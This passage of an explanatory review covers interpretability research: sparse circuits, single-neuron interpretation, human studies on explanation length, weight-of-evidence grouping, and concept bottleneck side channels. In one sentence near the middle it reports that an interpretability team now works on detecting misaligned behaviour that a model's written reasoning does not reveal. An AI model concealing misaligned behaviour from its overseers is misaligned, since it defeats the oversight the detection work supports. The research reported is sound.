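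An attribution graph shows the steps of the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so like any post-hoc explanation it may not be faithful to the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also object that the method doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. They add that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt.

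Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models that are simple enough to trace directly. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still do it. The search gives every unit an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task error and the circuit small. It holds each switched-off unit at its average value. Circuit size is the number of connections that remain.

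Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Switching off only the circuit sharply reduced performance on the task, so the model did depend on it.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. Gao and colleagues contrast such circuits with earlier ones built from sparse-autoencoder features, which needed thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections.

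In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit computes the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a good reconstruction.

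With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a more capable model, because there are more units and fewer connections per unit.

The main drawback of a sparse model is that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Even in their small models, the circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several units that also did other things. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

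A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

### The return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests. If so, the neurons themselves are a usable dictionary, and using them directly introduces no reconstruction error.

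*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. That is a tiny share of the network but still too many for most people to follow.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, as a working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had long taken as a sign of arbitrary mixing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds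 to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

Cammarata also audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By this preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles separately makes the result look better, since a neuron whose two poles have unrelated functions counts as two single-function units. It also allows up to twice as many attributes as neurons.

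Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools account for part of this change, but the figures are not directly comparable. Thezvi makes the same point in *I Can See Everything* about the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

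Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. The disagreement resembles the choice between general and split features. "Pointed shapes" is one attribute if a reader accepts a broad name, but several if the reader wants to know whether the model saw a cat or a car. Nanda also doubts that researchers can be sure they have found everything a neuron does, and a rare second role could matter a lot.

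*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with Goodfire's technical evidence. It concludes that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can predict when they will fire.

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They focus on what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

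In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. Explanations can also still be long. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

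*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons, which are attributes that need no extra training, on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model, they worked about as well as trained methods.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on problems that affect safety today, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

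## How many attributes people can follow

Psychology has two well-known estimates of how many things a person can keep in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller put the number at about seven. He counted in *chunks*, and a chunk can be several things that the person already knows as a unit. Lage, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and lowered the estimate to about four chunks for people who cannot rehearse the items or group them further.

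Neither number directly limits the length of an explanation, because an explanation usually stays on the screen. To check a weighted sum, a reader can look at each contribution in turn and remember only the running total. Checking 50 attributes this way is possible but tedious. What counts as one chunk also depends on the reader. "Hooked bill" is a single chunk for a birdwatcher, while someone new to birds may need a definition and a picture.

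Memory matters more when a reader has to compare attributes, or has to predict the model's next decision after the explanation is no longer visible. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on people, measuring how long they take, how well they predict the model's output, whether they notice its mistakes, and which explanations they prefer. A change that improves one measure can leave another the same or make it worse.

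### Longer rules take more time

Largely the same team ran two sets of experiments on response time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900. Participants read if-then rules about the tastes of aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one example, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and another rule pairs a windy weekend with fruit and grains. Participants saw an alien coughing at the weekend and had to say whether a suggested meal fitted the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines.

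The researchers varied the number of lines (from 2 to 10), the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5), and how often the input conditions recurred. They also introduced between one and five new concepts like "windy". Some versions gave each concept its own name and line, while others spelled it out wherever the rules used it. The table shows how each change affected the average response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

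| Change | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
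| Concepts spelled out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

After correction for the number of tests, the two effects involving new concepts were statistically significant in all four columns, and the effect of extra lines was significant in three. Longer recommendations and repetition each had a significant effect in only one column. A new concept took as much time as one and a half to six ordinary lines, so the length of an explanation is only a rough guide to how hard it is to read.

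The researchers had expected names to help, so the last row surprised them. It is evidence against combined attributes such as "exactly one of red head and barred wings", because people were faster when they didn't have to learn a new definition.

Part of the reason is that each name added a line, and the named versions were three lines longer on average. At the extra time per line shown in the table, that accounts for most of the gap in the first study but less than half in the second. The concepts were also arbitrary, and people saw each one only briefly. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which named intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster, provided that people recognised them. A name probably helps when the reader already knows it or will use it many times.

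The type of question also affected how well people did. Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict a recommendation, to check one, and to say whether changing one condition would change the answer. In the experiments on length, these what-if questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than the predictions, a bigger difference than eight extra lines made, and people got more of them wrong. This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, since people use them partly to ask such questions.

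Longer explanations had little effect on accuracy. In the second study, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. In the medicine version of the first study, accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because unfamiliar concepts made people concentrate.

This doesn't mean that people can follow rules of any length. Both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed, and both excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the second study, only 367 of the 900 participants remained. When the researchers set a time limit in pilot tests, accuracy was much lower. A reader in a hurry would probably make mistakes on rules that only slowed these participants down.

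People mostly rated explanations as harder to use when those explanations took them longer. But online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they had a reason to dislike any explanation that slowed them down.

The figures don't apply directly to weighted sums. A reader of if-then rules can skip any rule whose condition isn't met, but every nonzero term in a sum affects the result. Ten attributes in a sum may therefore take more work to follow than ten rules.

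### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested weighted sums on a more familiar subject, New York apartment prices, using four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

In the first experiment, every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. A linear model predicted the price, using only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for some participants and all eight facts for others. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose models and apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions matched for every apartment except one of the test apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

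After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw two weights guessed most accurately, and those who saw eight did worst, worse than even the groups that saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same results. The researchers had planned the comparison that showed the advantage of two weights, but they noticed the poor result for eight only when they went back over the data, so that result is less certain.

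Memory may not have been the main obstacle, even though eight is close to Miller's number. Predicting the price from eight weights takes eight multiplications and a long addition, and many participants probably didn't attempt it. People who saw only predictions could instead learn typical prices from the examples. In an explanation that lists contributions, like the woodpecker table at the start, the multiplication is already done, so eight contributions should be easier to follow than eight weights. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it can't show where between two and eight the difficulty begins.

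Participants who saw two weights understood the model better, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than those who saw an eight-fact model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because its estimates for these apartments were more accurate than the participants' own. In the first experiment, those who saw two weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

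### Noticing mistakes

The same experiments included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weights might be expected to help them spot the error.

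They also gave worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. On that apartment, people who had no model did better than people who had one.

Showing the weights caused the harm whether there were two or eight, so using fewer attributes didn't remedy it. To catch this mistake, a reader has to compare bathrooms with bedrooms, but the two-attribute model has no weight for bedrooms. Because a short explanation directs readers' attention to the attributes it includes, they may miss a problem with one it leaves out.

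Two later experiments suggest that people overlooked the odd layout and would have allowed for it if they had noticed. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers added a short note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. If so, warning people about unusual inputs may help them more than showing them fewer attributes.

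*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes when people work with concept bottleneck models. Twelve dermatology clinicians each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. For each photograph, a model suggested an answer and listed its scores for 22 attributes, such as "plaque" and "scale". Clinicians could change any score and see whether the suggestion changed. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

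When clinicians changed no scores, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which the researchers interpret as too much trust in a model that is right 70% of the time. When they did change scores, they agreed with its original answer only 65.6% of the time. Editing may have helped them notice mistakes, but they may also have edited mainly when they already had doubts. Editing made little difference to their own diagnoses, which were right 78.6% of the time among clinicians who used the feature and 78.0% among those who didn't, although the groups may have been too small to show a real difference.

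On photographs where clinicians made changes, they altered about 2.5 of the 22 attributes. The model gets about two attributes wrong on an average test image, so the low number may reflect how little there was to correct rather than a limit on attention. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's suggestion.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's attributes described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

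| Model | Suggested move only | Suggested move and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The attributes improved play, though the evidence is fairly weak (a one-tailed p-value of 0.042, with about 13 people per group). Players who edited the attributes did not do significantly better. They agreed with the model more often, but this did not lead to more correct moves with the accurate model, so some of them probably trusted it too much.

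Furby and colleagues kept the number of attributes fixed within each study. Their results show that people can benefit from seeing attributes, but not how many attributes are too many.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for an upper limit on the number of attributes in an explanation. One of their examples explains why a classifier called a photograph a bedroom, using a weighted sum of 37 attributes running from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower". They concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 attributes. Other researchers have since used this number as a guide, and Furby and colleagues cite it as a reason for putting their attributes in a scrollable list.

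The study had 125 online participants. Each looked at photographs of scenes, such as shops or hotels, with a list of attributes beside them, and ticked the attributes that were present. The screen also showed a weighted sum for each of four possible scenes, which changed with every tick. Participants then guessed which of the four scenes the classifier had chosen. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 attributes. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of attributes.

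| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Present attributes that people ticked | Correct prediction of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more attributes. They spent about 2.2 seconds per attribute in the shortest list and 1.4 seconds in the longest, so they may have checked each attribute less carefully. If the reported standard deviations of 25 to 29 points describe differences between people, the drop in recognition from 8 to 32 attributes is a little over twice its standard error. The drop from 16 to 32 could easily be chance.

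Yet prediction accuracy hardly changed. If 32 attributes were close to the most that people could use, accuracy should have begun to fall by then. One possible reason is that a longer list contains more evidence, and missing one attribute out of 32 often matters less than missing one out of 8.

To calculate these percentages for the three attribute groups, the researchers had a computer add up each scene's total from a participant's ticks, and took the scene with the highest total as that participant's prediction. They used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the classifier's answer. The percentages therefore measure how well people recognise attributes, and don't show whether anyone could follow a sum of 32 terms.

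Nobody tried the task with more than 32 attributes, so the study can't show that performance breaks down beyond that point. The one sign of strain is that ten photographs proved too long and overwhelming with 32 attributes, so people in that group saw five each, while everyone else saw ten.

The limit is based largely on people's stated preferences. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people a chart in which longer explanations matched the classifier more often, then offered them a choice of explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes.

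| Maximum number of attributes | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 64 | 6% |

The researchers point out that 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 attributes, but 73% chose 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a limit of 16. The question also asked people to balance length against fidelity, so their choices would probably change with the chart. More people might have wanted 64 attributes if 64 had matched the classifier far more often than 32. In their comments, some participants said they wanted as few attributes as possible, while others wanted the best match or weighed the gain from each increase.

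These preferences come from people who had each used only one kind of explanation, and none of them had used 64 attributes. Ratings can also be a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. In the blackjack study, players who saw only the accurate model's suggested moves rated its explanations 0.74 out of 1 on a standard questionnaire. Players who also saw the attributes rated them only slightly higher, at 0.78, although they played noticeably better. The trust scores in the bird study by Panousis and Marcos had a similar weakness.

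Finally, 32 is the size of the attribute set for all four scenes together, and some scenes used only part of it, so it isn't directly comparable to the usual measures of sparsity. A model with 30 effective concepts per class may seem to be within the limit of 32, but its whole set could contain hundreds of attributes.

The number of attributes in this study is most comparable to the number someone has to check in an image to follow one decision. Participants had to check the full list, because any attribute could affect one of the four totals. Readers have less to check when a model shows only the attributes that are active for one prediction. The results therefore apply better to people who have to judge for themselves which attributes are present than to people who are given a list of them.

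### Attributes that people can recognise

Even with eight attributes, participants missed more than a quarter of those that were present. Some attributes are hard to use however short the list is. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues fixed the number at five and compared three methods that find attributes automatically. Each method presents an attribute as an unnamed group of example image regions.

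The researchers' own method, HU-MCD, cuts photographs into objects and parts using a network trained on outlines drawn by people, then groups the pieces that the classifier represents similarly. An earlier method, ACE, groups pieces from a cruder kind of segmentation. Another, MCD, groups positions in the classifier's internal grid without cutting up the photographs, so its regions are blocky and may not follow the edges of objects.

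In the study, 41 people saw a highlighted region of a photograph and chose which of five attributes it belonged to. They also marked the attributes they could recognise and described each in one or two words. The last column leaves out attributes given the same description as another in the same question.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable attributes | Recognisable and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
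| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

With the number of attributes fixed, correct matches varied by 39 points depending on the method. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, going from 8 attributes to 32 lowered recognition by 15 points. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing clearer attributes can help at least as much as choosing fewer.

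MCD's results also show why attributes need to differ. People said they recognised half of its attributes but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly, and Grobrügge and colleagues found that many of the attributes for a class looked alike. A reader learns little more from a short list of five near-duplicates than from one of them.

Even with HU-MCD, people couldn't recognise the attributes about a third of the time. The study didn't test longer lists or measure whether people could use the attributes to predict the classifier's output. The researchers measured fidelity with a deletion test, which involved no human participants.

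### Different readers and tasks

The right number of attributes depends partly on how many decisions someone has to check. At the speeds Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded, checking 100 photographs would take about 29 minutes with 8 attributes and 77 minutes with 32. Few people would mind an extra half minute for one important diagnosis, but an extra 48 minutes is a lot for a routine check.

Someone who wants to understand the whole system may need a longer explanation. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied how people form a mental model of a recommender system, or their own idea of how it works. It separated *soundness*, how truthful an explanation is, from *completeness*, how much of the system it covers. (The DCI papers use "completeness" differently.) Completeness mattered more than soundness. More complete explanations helped people form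 better mental models, and people felt these explanations were more worth the effort of reading.

This is consistent with the experiments on time. Extra information can slow down a single answer and still help over many decisions, because the reader can reuse what they learn. But only certain kinds of information helped, so the result doesn't support longer lists in general. Twenty more attributes for one photograph may teach a reader less about a classifier than a description of how it combines the first five. Kulesza also later advised that explanations for people who aren't AI experts should be complete but not overwhelming.

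More detail can also make people too trusting. In a 2015 study of software that advises clinicians, cited by Lage and colleagues, Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. Short explanations or none prevented this but reduced trust. When the main danger is an unnoticed mistake, a longer explanation may be worse even if readers like it and can follow every line.

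Experts may be able to use more attributes than other people. A dermatologist might see several attributes of a mole as one familiar pattern, much as most people see "CIA" as one item instead of three letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested people who knew little about machine learning, but suggest that developers looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it matched the model more closely. In the work of Furby and colleagues, the clinicians and the blackjack players used their models differently, perhaps because the clinicians could rely on their own judgement while some players needed guidance. But the groups also had different tasks and models. To find out how far expertise raises the limit, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same task with attribute lists of several lengths.

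## Grouping attributes, ordering them and choosing how many to show

An explanation of a decision that depends on thirty attributes can merge related attributes, present them over several steps, or name a few and leave the rest unexplained. All three methods reduce how much a person has to read at once, but they can also hide important information.

### Evidence that adds up

The *weight of evidence* is a statistical measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed it as a unit for explaining classifiers. For evidence *e*, a hypothesis *h* and an alternative *h*′, it is

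woe(*h*/*h*′ : *e*) = log [*P*(*e*|*h*) / *P*(*e*|*h*′)].

Suppose a fever is four times as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it. A fever then has a weight of ln 4, or about +1.39, in favour of flu. By Bayes' rule, adding this weight to the prior log-odds of flu gives the log-odds after seeing the fever.

Several pieces of evidence add up in the same way:

woe(*h*/*h*′ : *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ) = Σ log [*P*(*e*ᵢ|*e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁, *h*) / *P*(*e*ᵢ|*e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁, *h*′)].

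If a cough is twice as likely with flu as without it among patients who have a fever, the cough adds ln 2, which brings the total to ln 8, or about 2.08. If the odds of flu were 1 to 8 before the examination, they are now even.

Each term is calculated given the evidence before it, so the order can change the individual weights but not their total. If a record gives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, whichever comes first gets all the weight for temperature and the other gets zero. Putting both in one group avoids this.

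A group's weight is the sum of the weights of its features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used this to explain a classifier that takes 30 measurements of cells from a breast tumour. They grouped the measurements by type into ten attributes. For example, the mean area, its standard error and the worst area became "area". In their example, the model predicts a malignant tumour. The initial odds, radius and area count slightly against this prediction, but concavity and compactness count very strongly for it.

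The classifier in this example is a naive Bayes model, which treats the measurements as independent within each class. But samples with a high mean area usually have a high worst area too, and the model counts both in full. The single line for "area" hides this double counting.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the number of parts in an explanation and the complexity of each. Simple parts are easier to reason about, but explaining a complicated classifier may take more of them than anyone can consider together.

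### Ruling out classes in steps

With 1,000 possible diseases, evidence for flu against the other 999 combined isn't very informative. The method therefore rules out classes in steps. It might first explain why the disease is probably viral and not bacterial, and then why it is probably flu and not another virus. If the classes have no natural grouping, the method looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports, and a penalty favours splits that keep about half of the remaining classes. Going from 1,000 classes to one then takes about ten steps. If each step shows five attributes, the reader sees only five at a time but up to 50 lines in total.

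The method can keep each step short by showing only attributes with a weight above 2 or below −2, a rule of thumb from the statistician I. J. Good. With natural logarithms, a weight of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so the rule can hide quite strong evidence. Three hidden attributes with weights of +1.9 each would together multiply the odds by about 300. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) presents the later version of the method, which also displays the total so that a reader can check how much is missing from the list.

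### What a group hides

Adding up weights keeps the total but hides any conflict within the group. Here are two invented patients, with two symptoms that an explanation merges into one attribute:

| | Symptom 1 | Symptom 2 | Merged attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Patient B | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The merged explanations are identical, but the cases are very different. If symptom 1 turns out to be a recording error, the evidence for patient A falls from +0.5 to −2.5, while for patient B it falls only to +0.2. A threshold of 2 makes this worse by removing patient A's strongest evidence from the explanation, because both symptoms would pass it separately but the merged attribute would not.

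Grouping is safer when the features in a group usually all support the hypothesis or all oppose it. The 2019 method can also form groups automatically, by repeatedly picking the features that together give the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. This tends to put supporting features together and leave opposing ones for later groups, which reduces cancellation. But the features in such a group may have nothing else in common, so the group may have no natural name.

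### How ten practitioners used it

In the 2021 paper, the researchers interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used the method to explain a classifier. The classifier sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle, using more than 50 features. Participants could look at single features or groups such as "length", and see the explanation all at once or in steps.

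The participants had no clear preference between features and groups, and all of them switched between the two. They used groups for an overview and single features to see exactly what had driven a prediction. People in customer-facing jobs more often answered in terms of groups, while those with more machine-learning experience tended to rely on features. Some of the experienced participants also distrusted the groups because they looked automated, although the researchers had made them by hand.

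Seven of the ten participants used the stepwise explanations to answer questions about why the model had rejected certain categories. But only the stepwise version could answer those questions precisely, so the result doesn't show that it is better for other purposes. One participant compared the steps to a story of how the model reached its prediction.

Seven of the ten participants also struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and two gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values. Even a short explanation can be hard to read if it uses an unfamiliar unit. Ten people are too few for statistical conclusions, and all were practitioners, so other readers may have different preferences.

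### A few named attributes and a remainder

Grouping attributes can't help if the model relies on something that none of them describe. Some methods therefore include an unnamed remainder for what the named attributes don't capture.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, first fit a sparse linear rule that predicts a classifier's answers from attributes that people have labelled as present or absent. They then keep this rule fixed and add a second one that uses the network's internal features:

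class scores = *W* · *A*(*x*) + *V* · *U* · *f*(*x*).

*A*(*x*) holds the attribute labels and *f*(*x*) the internal features. *U* reduces those features to *r* unnamed numbers, and *V* gives each number a weight for each class. The attribute part and the feature part are trained one after the other, because if they were trained together, the feature part could copy the network's final layer and make the attributes redundant.

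| Classifier | Answers matched by named attributes | With unnamed numbers added |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor scenes | 95.7% (6 attributes) | not needed |
| 16 types of scene | 46.2% (29 attributes) | over 75% (8 numbers) |
| Concept bottleneck model, 200 birds | 29.4% (from a set of 112) | over 80% (8 numbers) |

The scene images came from a different collection than the training images. On them, even a linear rule using all the network's features matched only 97.7% of the indoor-outdoor answers and 78.0% of the answers for 16 scene types.

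The match rate, which averaged 46.2%, also varied widely between classes. The named attributes matched 99.0% of the classifier's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5% of its answers for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven of the 16 classes.

To choose *r*, Ramaswamy and colleagues find how many unnamed numbers would be enough without any attributes, then subtract the number of attributes in use. For the 16 types of scene, this gave 32 − 29 = 3, but they needed eight to get close to the limit. The subtraction assumes that each attribute replaces one unnamed number, and several types of scene had no attributes that described them well.

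For the birds, adding eight unnamed numbers raised the match from 29.4% to over 80%. A remainder that looks small can therefore add more to the match than the named attributes do. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against using a small remainder as proof that a model is interpretable. However, the 29.4% may understate the match for the bottleneck model, because the human labels are noisy and the researchers had only about 17 images per species to fit the rule.

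Post-hoc bottleneck models can have a remainder too. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a linear classifier on the attributes, hold it fixed, and then add a linear correction that uses all the network's features. The table shows accuracy on the true labels.

| Dataset | Attributes | Original network | Attributes only | With remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
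| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the remainder must have changed the answer for at least 16% of the images. For those images, the named attributes alone would give a different class, so they can't explain the model's answer. Even the attributes-only results may overstate how much the names explain, since Schmalwasser and colleagues got competitive accuracy from random attributes in this kind of model.

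Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the remainder changed answers mostly when the attribute part had low confidence and was likely to be wrong. They acknowledge that the remainder may dominate when the attributes are insufficient. Even when the answer stays the same, the remainder may supply most of the winning margin. In tests reported in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), adding a remainder raised performance slightly but did not significantly change how much the model improved when people corrected its attributes.

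### Measuring what the remainder does

In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra call any path that bypasses the attributes a *side channel*. They measure how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel's output with the same value for every image. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of predictions that don't change.

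Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the attributes already gave both digits. A flexible rule could have computed the sum without the side channel.

The researchers then added a training penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the side channel. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights in one linear model that predicted whether celebrities looked young were on unnamed numbers. With it, large weights moved to attributes such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

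Dependence on the side channel was harder to remove from models with simple rules. On the addition task, models with a linear rule were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A linear rule can't express the necessary combinations of digits, so the side channel has to supply them. Models with a richer set of logical rules, taken from decision trees, achieved near-perfect accuracy and independence.

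The score can be misleadingly high when one answer is very common. If a model outputs "yes" for 90% of the images both with and without its side channel, the score is at least 80% whatever the attributes contribute.

### Optimising several goals at once

LIME puts a price on complexity and minimises the total cost. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, extend this idea to several goals. An explanation in their method is a list of scores, one for each input feature, and the method chooses the scores that minimise

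λ_F *L*_faithfulness + λ_R *L*_robustness + λ_S *L*_smoothness + λ_C *L*_complexity.

- The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between the scores and the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. Another version compares outputs.
- The robustness loss grows when similar inputs get different explanations.
- The smoothness loss grows when similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get different scores.
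- The complexity loss is the sum of the scores' absolute values, as in the lasso.

The user sets the λ values. With only the faithfulness and complexity terms, the method shrinks each feature's gradient as the lasso shrinks a weight, here by λ_C/(2λ_F). Suppose three features have gradients of 4, 1 and 0.3. With both λ values at 0.5, the scores are 3.5, 0.5 and 0, so the explanation has two features. With λ_F = 0.2 and λ_C = 0.8, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, leaving one feature. But an input with gradients of 4, 3 and 2.5 would keep all three features at the same setting. The user therefore sets a penalty per unit of score, and the number of features varies between inputs.

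Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with four others on eight mathematical functions, mainly with three input features. For most functions, only their method covered the full range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, both have a setting for how far from the input they sample. For some functions, changing this setting made explanations both less faithful and less robust. A method that blends existing explanations was limited by the quality of those explanations. An evolutionary search found many good explanations but left gaps in the range, and users couldn't choose a particular balance between faithfulness and robustness.

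The new method had an advantage in these tests because it directly minimises the losses used to score it. LIME also ran without its usual complexity penalty, and there were only three features to choose from, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well LIME can keep explanations short.

The complexity loss is also only a rough substitute for the number of features. Three scores of 0.1 have a lower loss than a single score of 1, although they make a longer list. In the survey by Subhash and colleagues, complexity means the mental effort an explanation demands, which neither the loss nor the number of features measures directly.

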